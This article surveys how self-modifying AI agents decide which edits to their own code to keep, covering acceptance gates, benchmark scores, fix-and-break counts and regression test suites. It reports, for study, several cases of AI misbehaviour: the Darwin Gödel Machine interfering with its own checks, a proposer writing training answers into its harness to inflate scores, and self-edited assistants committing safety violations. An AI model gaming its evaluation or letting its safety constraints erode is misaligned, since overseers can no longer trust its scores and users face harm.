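# Quality regression detection for systems that change their own code

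## How a system that rewrites its own code decides what to keep

A self-modifying AI system is a program that edits the code it runs on and keeps some of the edits. Nearly all current examples are agents, which combine a large language model with ordinary software that lets it act over many steps, such as running commands, changing files and searching documents. This software, called the *harness*, prompts the model, gives it tools, carries out the actions it chooses and manages its memory. Some papers, including *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), call it a *scaffold*. These systems usually try to improve themselves by changing the harness, leaving the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) as they are.

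Any edit can cause a *regression*, a loss of quality. Programmers have looked for regressions in ordinary software for decades, mostly by rerunning old tests after each change. A system that rewrites itself needs the same protection, but it may make dozens of edits that no person reads, and skill at open-ended tasks is harder to check than the output of a sorting routine.

### The loop

At any moment one version of the system, the *incumbent*, is in use. It works through a batch of tasks and leaves a record of commands, outputs, errors and test results. A *proposer* reads the record, picks a weakness and writes a changed version, the *candidate*. The candidate runs on a set of tasks and earns a score. A rule called the *gate* then determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. Accepting it is a *commit*; otherwise the incumbent stays. If a commit later proves harmful, a rollback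 restores an older version. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the step compactly. With $A_t$ for the version in use at round $t$ and $\tilde{A}_{t+1}$ for the candidate,

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the gate accepts the candidate,} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Systems differ in the test a change must pass to be kept. A *greedy gate* accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current version. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) requires more: the edited code must have run, and the candidate must do no worse than the starting harness on tasks that played no part in writing the edit.

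Systems that rewrite their own code edit their prompts, tools, memory handling and control code, such as the rule for when a task counts as finished. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let four models each rewrite the same 49-line harness. Within two rounds, all four had added a limit on how much command output enters the conversation, a time limit for commands, and a way to shorten the conversation when it grows too long.

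Most of a coding agent's edits do not modify the agent itself. Repairing a customer's program, for example, changes only the program. Zhou and colleagues count an edit as a change to the agent only if it stays in the agent and affects how it handles later tasks. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent has improved.

### From proof to benchmark scores

The best-known design for a self-rewriting program blocks every harmful edit by requiring a proof that the edit is beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The program's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the reward the program can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates small rewriting programs, each paired with a proof. Once it proves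 that running a rewriting program now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone, it runs that program, which may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher.

The comparison is strict because "leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search, and with it any better rewrite the unmodified machine might find later. A rewrite passes only if adopting it now has higher expected utility than waiting. If the axioms are true, the machine will never accept a rewrite that lowers expected utility. But it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak (Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that they cannot prove some truths) or because the proof would take too long.

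*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to a language-model agent will help. For example, a tool that runs tests may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how the model was trained. The system therefore runs each changed version on a benchmark and uses the score in place of a proof. A proof would have covered the machine's whole future, but the score covers only a finite sample of tasks, so a version can do well on the sample and still be worse overall.

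### Tasks, attempts and held-out sets

Most of these experiments use coding tasks because a computer can grade them. In SWE-bench, the best-known collection, the agent receives a software repository and the text of a real GitHub issue, then edits the repository to resolve the issue. The grader runs tests that the agent has not seen, and the task counts as solved only if they pass. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that the full collection has 2,294 problems. A smaller version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks and, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), used 93 professional screeners. The screening was meant to leave only tasks that an agent can solve.

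The usual measure is *pass@1*, the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt each. The leaderboard for Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, reports *pass@2*, which also counts tasks the agent solves on a second attempt after seeing the test feedback from the first.

A score is weaker evidence of improvement if the proposer has studied the tasks used to compute it. In one of Xu's exploratory runs, on the GAIA2 benchmark of assistant tasks, the proposer wrote the text and reference answers of training tasks into the harness. The training score rose from 31.67 to 55.00, but the score on tasks the proposer had never seen rose only from 44 to 47. This is the reason for using a *held-out set*, a group of tasks that the proposer cannot access and that serve only to judge candidates.

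### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an early version of the full loop. Every version goes into an archive with its results. In each round the best version so far looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and implements it in its own code. "Best" refers to a utility in which the benchmark score carries half the weight:

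$$U = 0.5 \cdot \text{score} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{time}}{300\ \text{s}}\right)\right)$$

If the agent runs out of time, $U$ is halved. Suppose it solves a task for $2 in two minutes. It scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85, and would score 0.35 if it used the same money and time without solving the task. But an agent that gave up immediately and spent nothing would score 0.5, the same as one that solved the task using all the money and time it was allowed. Which versions the loop keeps therefore depends on how the weights were set, and a version with higher utility may not solve more tasks.

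With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model, the system solved 17% of a fixed random sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks at the start and 53% in round 14. The run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000. The score fluctuated along the way, with 38% in round 4, 27% in round 8, 47% in round 9 and 27% again in round 13. Some of this is surely noise. Each new edit starts from the best version in the archive, not the latest, which limits the damage from a bad edit and amounts to an automatic rollback. The 53% probably slightly overstates the system's ability, because the same tasks also helped determine which versions were selected.

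However, the edits brought little improvement on mathematics and science questions. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning aids interrupted a model that already reasoned well on its own.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues keep an archive too, with a much lower bar for entry. Any new agent that compiles and can still edit code gets in, whatever its score. The score comes into play when the system picks a parent for the next edit. The chance of selection rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. A successor system, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe, uses a similar rule and spells it out. An agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working offspring gets the weight

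$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive. An agent exactly at that average with three offspring has weight 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. One that scores ten percentage points lower but has no offspring yet has weight 0.27, so the weaker agent is about twice as likely to become the next parent.

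Because benchmark runs are expensive, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent in stages. The agent first tries 10 tasks, enough to show whether it can still edit code. If it passes, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive tries another 140, for a total of 200. The closest comparisons, those among the top agents, are therefore based on the most tasks, while many agents in the archive have scores based on 60 or fewer.

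After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. The first agent scored about the same on both, so the subset is not easier in general. The best agent scored about seven points higher on the subset, probably because it was selected for its performance on those tasks. The loop also had no strictly held-out set. On SWE-bench, the step that planned each edit read the hidden tests of a failed task, though it was instructed not to tailor the improvement to any single issue.

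Results on tasks not used during evolution are better evidence that the edits were useful. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot made a modest gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The edits also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model. With the newer model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of a 200-task sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

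Two versions in the winning SWE-bench agent's history, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A greedy gate would have refused both. We don't know whether another route would have led as far, but refusing every apparent loss can block a path to a better agent.

### What stays fixed, and where things stand in late 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot change the archive, the method of choosing parents or the procedure that plans each edit. *Hyperagents* makes that last procedure editable, so the part that writes the edits can rewrite itself. The evaluator, task data, model and number of rounds stay fixed, as does the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues fix these partly to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had interfered with its own checks in one experiment. They also split the data more carefully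 where overfitting seemed likely. For predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, they use 100 tasks whose results the proposer may read, 100 for choosing parents and 100 only for the final test.

The 2025 scores are now out of date. The first SWE-bench results, in October 2023, were 1.96%, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). By September 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 97.00%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), and the evaluation firm Vals AI had archived the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI had stopped reporting it in February, saying that the tasks had increasingly appeared in models' training data. Better models account for much of the increase. In Xu's experiment, the bare 49-line harness scores 78% on SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both before and after five rounds of self-editing.

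Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. The harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for itself beat the 49-line original by an average of 4.95 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.6) on held-out tasks from five benchmarks. They performed about as well as Codex, the harness that OpenAI's engineers built for the same models. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that an automatically evolved harness achieved state-of-the-art results on two difficult coding benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, without changes to the model's weights.

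Not every system tests whether a change improves performance before keeping it. A system called Self-Harness does, and commits a change only if the total score rises on either the development tasks or the held-out tasks and falls on neither. Xu's loop makes no such comparison. A new version must stay within a limit on added lines, change nothing outside the harness and complete one trial run with a mock model. The proposer judges whether it solves more tasks than the previous version.

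### Why an unnoticed regression costs more here

When a self-modifying system adopts a bad change, the damaged version writes the next edit, whereas a programmer who commits a bad change to a web shop is still just as able to fix it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of the process, in which the adopted version handles both later tasks and later modifications.

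Xu's weakest result shows how one harmful change can lead to more. In round 1, GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model from the same family as Sol, added a routine that deleted old messages once a conversation grew too long. The routine guaranteed keeping only the system prompt and the task description. In tasks that involve talking to a user, it also deleted the user's requests, which arrive later in the conversation. The model then repeatedly inspected its surroundings until time ran out. Luna read the records of these long runs, took their length as a sign of useless repetition, and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three more rounds. The share of runs that timed out rose from 5.6% to 30.6%, and the average score ended at 37.24, 9.23 points below that of the harness Luna had started with. Comparing scores with the original harness after the first round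 might well have stopped this decline.

Xu attributes the spiral to misjudgement, but the design has a second hazard. The solver and proposer share one harness, so a routine that deletes a customer's request can also delete the evidence the proposer needs. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect when they removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and made it always edit its latest working version. One poor self-edit then made later improvements harder to reach. Weak models seem especially vulnerable. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-5-Nano, a small model, suffered a 68.2% relative drop in performance when it tried to evolve its own tools.

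A system can lose the ability to make further edits even as its task score rises. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update is a real improvement, but the updated agent has no chance of producing another edit that meets their requirements. A gate based only on task scores would commit that first update.

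## What counts as getting worse

Papers on self-modifying systems use the word "regression" for at least five things: a change in behaviour, failure on a task the agent used to solve, a lower average score, a decline in a property the gate does not measure, and a weaker ability to make further improvements. These often occur together, but each can occur alone, so a gate that checks for only one can miss the others.

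### Five kinds of regression

A change in behaviour is the broadest of these and often does no harm. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that improve another agent's harness and can also rewrite their own. One model added a routine that detects the third identical run of a shell command and returns the stored output. This changes how the system behaves, but it still gets the same answer as long as no file has changed between runs. Tests can detect such a change, but someone still has to decide whether it makes the system worse.

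With pass-or-fail grading, the average doesn't fall if the candidate gains at least as many tasks as it loses, so it hides the losses. With partial credit, the average can fall even though the agent still solves every task it solved before, for example when the pass mark is 0.5 and the score on each of those tasks slips from 0.9 to 0.8.

Average scores can also stay the same while reliability falls. Suppose the incumbent solves 80 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the other 20, while the candidate solves each of the 100 tasks on 80% of attempts. Both have an expected pass@1 of 80%. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses a stricter measure, $\text{pass}^k$, the share of tasks an agent solves in all of $k$ attempts. With five attempts, the incumbent still scores 80%, but the candidate scores about 33%, because $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

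Cost, speed and safety can all get worse while the task score rises. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a new tool interface that uses fewer tokens but weakens the limits on what the agent may do. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) reports cases observed in a simulated personal assistant. The assistant first worked through ordinary tasks and could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switched off self-editing and gave the same new tasks to the assistant and to a copy that had never edited itself. These tasks had a safety constraint, such as not sharing private records with people who don't need them. Across three models, the edited assistant completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but it also committed safety violations that the unedited copy avoided.

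It had no way to notice, because it received feedback on task completion but never on safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers two possible reasons for such drift: safety training may be shallow enough for later changes to erode, and repeated feedback on success may make an agent focus more on the goal and less on its constraints. How often this happens in ordinary use is unknown, because Das and colleagues searched for task sequences that would produce the failure and selected safety tests that the unedited copy passed.

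A system can lose its ability to improve further while its score rises, as in the case Cai and colleagues constructed. It can also keep that ability when its score falls, as when two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored below their parents.

### Fixes, breaks and ties

To see lost tasks, one has to compare the two versions task by task. A *fix* is a task that the candidate solves and the incumbent fails, a *break* is the reverse, and a *tie* is a task on which both get the same result. Suppose the incumbent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the candidate fixes 12 and breaks 9:

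| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent solves | 51 | 9 (breaks) | 60 |
| Incumbent fails | 12 (fixes) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

With $F$ fixes and $B$ breaks among $n$ tasks, the score changes by $(F - B)/n$, here three percentage points. The *break rate* is the number of breaks divided by the number of tasks the incumbent solved, here 9/60, or 15%. *SAGE* (2026) calls this the regression rate. The *fix rate* is the number of fixes divided by the number of tasks the incumbent failed, here 12/40, or 30%. The 79 ties do not affect the change in score. The same three-point rise could have come from 3 fixes and no breaks, or from 30 fixes and 27 breaks, which would be a break rate of 45%.

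### Is a break worse than a missing fix?

Whether this candidate is worth having depends on how many fixes one break cancels out. If that number is $w$, the candidate is an improvement when $F > wB$. With $F = 12$ fixes and $B = 9$ breaks, the break-even value of $w$ is 12/9, or about 1.33. The candidate is therefore an improvement if breaks and fixes count equally, but not if one break cancels out one and a half fixes.

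The argument for a higher weight is that people rely on what works. They build routines around the tasks a system can do and stop checking the results, whereas they have usually found some other way to handle the tasks it fails. Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, takes this side and treats breaks as release accidents. In one run, AgentDevel's gate refused a candidate with 42 fixes and 28 breaks but accepted a later one with 18 fixes and 4 breaks, though both had a net gain of 14. (The gate also considers whether the fixes fall in the category of failure that the edit targeted, and the refused candidate did worse on that as well.)

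Guarding against breaks seems to lower the average score only slightly. On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the system scored 34.2% on test tasks with this gate and 35.0% without it. Without the gate, breaks on development tasks rose from 18 to 95, though I would not rely on the exact counts.

Zhang reports 214 fixes and 18 breaks with the gate, and 230 fixes and 95 breaks without it. The net gain is larger with the gate (196 against 135), yet the final development score is higher without it (81.0% against 78.5%). Variation between repeated runs may explain the mismatch.

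Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, are stricter. In their system, an agent writes new rules for itself after a failure, and a gate tests each rule by replaying up to three failed sessions and up to two that had gone well. The gate refuses the rule if any score drops by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, however large the gain elsewhere. Over 16 runs, it refused 383 rules after replay. In 211 of those refusals (55%), the rule had improved the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work. Some of that damage is probably noise, since agents vary from one run to the next.

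Cai and colleagues take the other side: a change is good if it raises the expected reward over everything users ask for, and losses on solved tasks are acceptable if gains elsewhere outweigh them. Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate, $L$ the contribution of the failed tasks to the change in expected reward, and $\delta$ a limit on the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks the incumbent solves. Then

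$$\text{total gain} \;\geq\; L - (1 - Z)\,\delta.$$

If results in the example do not vary between runs, then $Z = 0.4$, $L = 0.12$ and $\delta = 0.15$, so the gain is at least $0.12 - 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.03$. This lower bound equals the three-point gain in the table because every change on a solved task was a loss. On this view, the candidate is an improvement if the 100 tasks are a fair sample of what users want.

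As the agent gets better, a fixed tolerance eventually prevents the gate from confirming any improvement, because the gate counts the largest loss the tolerance allows. An agent that fails only 10% of tasks can gain at most 0.10 on them, but a tolerance of 0.15 on the rest allows a loss of $0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.135$. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that uses evidence of the candidate's actual losses.

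Much of the disagreement is about what a task represents. A benchmark task is usually a sample of similar work, and nobody needs that particular bug repaired again, so it matters little which tasks the agent solves. In a product, a task may be one customer's weekly report, and another customer's gain doesn't make up for losing it. The expected total could account for some of this by giving important tasks more weight. But the reward that Cai and colleagues use depends only on the task and the output, so it leaves out the harm of breaking something that used to work. It therefore makes sense to weight gains and breaks equally when searching on a benchmark, but to weight breaks more heavily once people depend on the system.

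### How often edits break things

In VERSE, a proposer reads a coding agent's failed runs and edits the agent's harness, usually over six rounds, with 110 training tasks to learn from and 50 validation tasks to choose between versions. Across 18 runs, the submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, a net gain of 14, or less than one task per run. These counts exclude the half of all changes in outcome that did not recur when the researchers ran the task again. Keeping the version with the best validation score, instead of the last one, limits the damage.

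The proposers could test a draft before submitting it, but only 17 of 170 tests showed a draft fixing a failing task it targeted. Testing on failing tasks also cannot show whether a draft breaks a task that previously passed, which the proposer in the most successful run learned only after running into the problem.

The proposer found that 41 of the agent's 79 failed training runs used a Python interpreter without the test framework. Its first edit addressed this and other common faults, and only 2 runs failed this way in the next round. But the edit also broke two validation tasks while fixing three. The proposer's notes attribute the damage to a rule that switched the interpreter even in projects that manage their own. When the proposer reviewed the round, it saw that it had tested its drafts only on tasks it hoped to fix. It then added an instruction to its own prompt to try every draft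 on two failing tasks and one that the agent already solves, and wrote a routine that blocks an untested submission once.

In the second round, all three of its draft tests included a solved task. The new edit fixed both broken tasks and four others but broke one, which raised the validation score from 17 to 22 out of 50. The resulting harness solved 42.3% of held-out Python tasks, compared with 34.0% for the original.

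Other proposers that could edit their own instructions also began including a solved task in their draft tests. Together they did so in 34 of 81 drafts, compared with 2 of 89 for proposers with fixed instructions. It is less clear whether this practice produces better agents. When Wang and colleagues added self-editing to proposers that already had the testing tools, the selected harness improved in three of eight comparisons and got worse in five, with one run per configuration.

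### When a good score leads nowhere

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent favour high-scoring agents when choosing which to edit next. This makes sense if a better coding agent is also a better starting point for further edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) found that this link is weak and called the problem the *metaproductivity-performance mismatch*.

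They borrow the word *clade* from biology for an agent together with all its descendants. The *clade-metaproductivity* of an agent $a$, or CMP, is the score one can expect from the best member of its clade when the budget runs out:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right],$$

where $C(a)$ is the final clade and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. (This form assumes that the search can tell which member is best.) Nobody knows this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all results in the clade so far:

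$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by the clade}}.$$

Suppose agent X solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 and 2 of 10. Its estimate, which pools all three results, is 11/30, or 37%. Agent Y solves only 4 of 10, but its children solve 6 and 7, so its estimate is 17/30, or 57%. A search that ranks agents by their own scores would edit X next, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit Y. It uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around that agent's estimate and selects the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for agents with fewer results, so they still have a chance of being selected.

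To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues ran each search to the end and recorded the best score among each agent's descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They then correlated that score with the value the search had used to judge the agent. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect linear prediction. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more test results.

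| Search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.444 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in how good the best descendant is. The clade estimate does better, even though Wang and colleagues excluded the branch with the best descendant so that the answer would not leak into the prediction. However, each search built its own tree, so the rows describe different sets of agents. A new candidate also has no descendants, so its clade estimate is just its own score, and a gate cannot use the estimate to tell whether the candidate is a dead end.

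The methods that predicted better also produced somewhat better agents. Each search began with the same agent, which solved 40% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and was allowed up to 800 task attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which ran into repeated errors partway through, reached 50.0%. On Polyglot, the three started at 20.3% and reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4% respectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in computation was clearer. It used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though part of the saving came from running edits and tests in parallel. An older comparison is consistent with these results. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) lists published results in which a greedy variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 39.7% on SWE-bench,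 against 50% for the full system.

Wang and colleagues also prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel Machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it runs or what happened before, that proofs use none of the budget, and that each edit uses exactly one unit of it. These assumptions suit a search on a benchmark but are much less suited to a system in daily use, because its users have to live with every version along the way. The theorem does not cover how well a search does with estimates of CMP.

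An agent whose descendants do well is not necessarily good at making edits, since they may do well only because they started from a strong agent. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a *swap test* that separates editing skill from the strength of the starting agent. In this test, an earlier and a later version of the proposer each edit the same starting system on the same budget, and the resulting systems are compared on held-out tasks. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later versions from the same start on equal budgets.

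### Better, no worse, or not much worse

Once it is clear which property matters, a gate still has to ask the right question about it. Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's true quality minus the incumbent's. The gate can ask:

- whether the candidate is better, $\Delta > 0$, which is a test of *superiority*;
- whether it is no worse, $\Delta \geq 0$;
- whether it is no worse by more than a margin $\varepsilon$, $\Delta \geq -\varepsilon$, which is a test of *non-inferiority*.

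The answers can differ for the same data. For the candidate that went from 60 to 63, a rough 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 12. This rules out a loss of more than 10 points but not a loss of more than 5, and it does not establish that the candidate is better, or even that it is no worse. A greedy gate would still accept the candidate.

A gate that requires proof that a candidate is no worse will reject most edits that make the agent cheaper without changing its accuracy. When an edit has no effect on accuracy, the confidence interval for the change will nearly always extend below zero, however many tasks the gate uses. Accepting any candidate without a statistically significant drop has the opposite fault, because a small enough test will miss almost any loss. A margin of tolerated loss avoids both problems, because with enough tasks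 the interval for a harmless edit fits inside it. However, the gate then accepts real losses smaller than the margin, and these can add up over many commits.

A gate can apply different tests to different properties. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires a candidate to beat the incumbent by a set amount on at least one main objective and to stay within a margin of a fixed older version on every ability the operators want to protect. The candidate must also pass mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools it may use, whatever its gains in score. An edit could therefore qualify by saving money, as long as accuracy stays within its margin. Lonkar supports the design with proofs and a simulation but has not tried it on a real agent. Tayebati and colleagues built a similar gate, with 0.05 as both the required gain and the margin.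 Agents with their full system completed more tasks than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* allows no violations of safety rules. The agent must comply in every one of three to five attempts at each test case, because even one forbidden action is a breach. But an agent that breaks a rule in one attempt out of ten will still get through five attempts at a test case without a violation 59% of the time.

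## Regression test suites and what they miss

Comparing two versions of an agent on benchmark tasks takes many model calls. Checking whether an edit has changed what the harness code does takes far less compute, and the standard tool for it is a *regression test suite*. Each test runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. If the incumbent passes a test and the candidate fails it, the edit has changed behaviour that the test checks.

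### A record of accepted behaviour

The expected values in a regression test suite describe how the code behaved when someone last accepted it. The simplest gate based on such a suite rejects any candidate that fails a test the current version passes.

When every test in a regression suite passes, the candidate still gives the recorded results on the recorded inputs, but it may now give different results on other inputs. The recorded results may also have been wrong from the start, in which case fixing the bug would make a test fail. Much of a harness is text for a language model. A test can check that the prompt still contains an instruction, but only running the agent can show how well the model follows it.

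Agents often write new tests along with their changes, but these are no substitute for the old ones. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work on a numerical computing framework, reports that 44.1% to 65.4% of failed attempts, depending on the agent, broke something that had worked before. In 19 of Codex 5.5's failures, every test the agent had added passed, but an older test broke.

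### Coverage and mutation score

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. *Mutation score* measures how well the tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=`. A suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

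Suppose a harness uses this function to shorten long command output, and has two tests for it:

```python
def shorten(text, limit=1000):
    if len(text) <= limit:
        return text
    return text[:limit] + "..."

def test_short():
    assert shorten("ok") == "ok"

def test_long():
    assert shorten("abcdef", limit=3) == "abc..."
```

Together the tests run every line of the function, so coverage is 100%. If an edit lowers the default limit from 1,000 characters to 100, both tests still pass, because the first uses a two-character text and the second sets its own limit. But the agent now loses everything after the first 100 characters of any command output, perhaps including the error message it needed.

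Coverage misses the gap because a line counts as covered even if no test depends on the values in it. Four mutants make the gap visible:

| Mutant | Result |
|---|---|
| default limit 999 instead of 1,000 | survives |
| `<` instead of `<=` | survives |
| `>` instead of `<=` | killed by both tests |
| empty string instead of `"..."` | killed by `test_long` |

The mutation score is 2/4, or 50%. A third test, which checks that a text of exactly 1,000 characters comes back whole, kills both surviving mutants and would also have caught the drop to 100. The suite now kills all four mutants, but the score covers only the mutants the tool happened to make, and all three tests would still pass if an edit raised the default to 2,000.

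### Searching for a stronger suite

*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2026) presents TeSearch, which uses a language model to write test suites with high coverage and a high mutation score. It is also designed to keep the suites small, because the suite has to run on every candidate and a model with limited context has to read the failures.

The search starts with a few suites that the model writes without any instruction about size. TeSearch runs them and measures each suite's quality by multiplying its coverage by its mutation score. It then sorts the suites into size ranges, because large suites would tend to crowd out small ones if all were compared together. Within each range, it keeps a suite unless another is better on quality or size and no worse on the other.

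At each later step, TeSearch picks a size range and gives the model two existing suites of about that size. It also provides the program's source code, marking the lines that the better suite doesn't cover and the mutants it doesn't detect. TeSearch then asks the model to write a new suite with a specific number of tests. Models often write more or fewer than requested, so TeSearch tracks the typical error and adjusts its requests. The search favours quality at first, and small size only once quality is high. After 50 model calls, it returns the smallest suite among those with the highest quality.

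On 129 Python modules, the suites written with GPT-5.4 averaged 99.5% coverage and killed 92.0% of the mutants held back from the search, using 38.6 tests per module. OpenEvolve, the strongest competing method with the same model, reached 96.3% coverage and killed 85.8% of those mutants, using 51.5 tests per module.

### Which edits the tests catch

Mutants are artificial, so Cheng and colleagues also tried the suites on the kinds of edit that a self-modifying agent might make. They used eight modules from the harness of mini-swe-agent, an open coding agent. GPT-5.4 wrote 64 revisions of each module from a list of 16 pairs of instructions. Each pair described a harmless improvement and a similar edit that goes wrong. For example, one instruction was to cache the result of a function that depends only on its inputs, and its partner was to cache the result of a function that reads the clock.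 In one of the faulty revisions, every message to the agent carried the same out-of-date time.

Two people checked whether each of the 512 revisions did what the instruction asked, and 470 passed. Of these, 253 preserved the module's behaviour and 217 changed it. The repository's own tests rejected 25.3% of the behaviour-changing revisions, and the generated suites rejected 59.9%.

| Module's job | Behaviour-changing revisions | Rejected by repository's tests | Rejected by generated suite |
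|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's main loop | 17 | 53% | 59% |
| Run commands and capture output | 25 | 72% | 92% |
| Read the model's tool calls | 29 | 28% | 55% |
| Read actions written as text | 25 | 4% | 56% |
| Mark which parts of a prompt to cache | 29 | 17% | 41% |
| Turn messages into plain text | 35 | 6% | 60% |
| Call the model and track cost | 38 | 3% | 42% |
| Merge configuration settings | 19 | 58% | 95% |

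Cheng and colleagues attribute the variation to the purpose of the repository's tests. Developers wrote them to check that each module does its job, whereas a suite built to kill mutants also checks details such as a separator, a default value or the type of an error. These details matter most in modules that parse the model's output or prepare its input. For instance, changing a separator leaves the code running but can stop the next module from finding the agent's command. In the main loop, the generated suite caught only one more revision than the repository's tests (10 against 9), although a mistake there can affect every task. One revision to the module that runs commands stopped a successful submission from ending the agent's run.

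The stricter suites wrongly rejected 10 of the 253 harmless revisions (4.0%), while the repository's tests rejected none. Each decision took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for the repository's tests, and needed no model calls.

The generated suites still passed 87 of the 217 behaviour-changing revisions, or 40%. The harm depends on how often a proposer writes such edits. If 10 of every 100 edits changed behaviour by accident, the generated suites would let through about 4 of them and 86 of the 90 harmless edits, so 4.4% of accepted edits would be bad. The figure would be 7.7% with the repository's tests and 10% with no tests. The generated suites therefore cut the share of bad edits by about 43% relative to the repository's tests, but a gate still needs some other check on what the agent can do. The real rates may differ because GPT-5.4 made these mistakes on instruction,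 and a proposer's unintended ones could be easier or harder to catch. Cheng and colleagues also did not test whether an agent that evolves behind this gate ends up better.

### When the change is wanted

Many improvements to a harness change its behaviour. In Xu's experiment, for example, all four models added a limit on command output. A thorough suite for the original harness could well check that long output is returned in full, and the gate would then reject the new limit. The 4.0% false-alarm rate doesn't include such cases, because it covers only edits meant to preserve behaviour.

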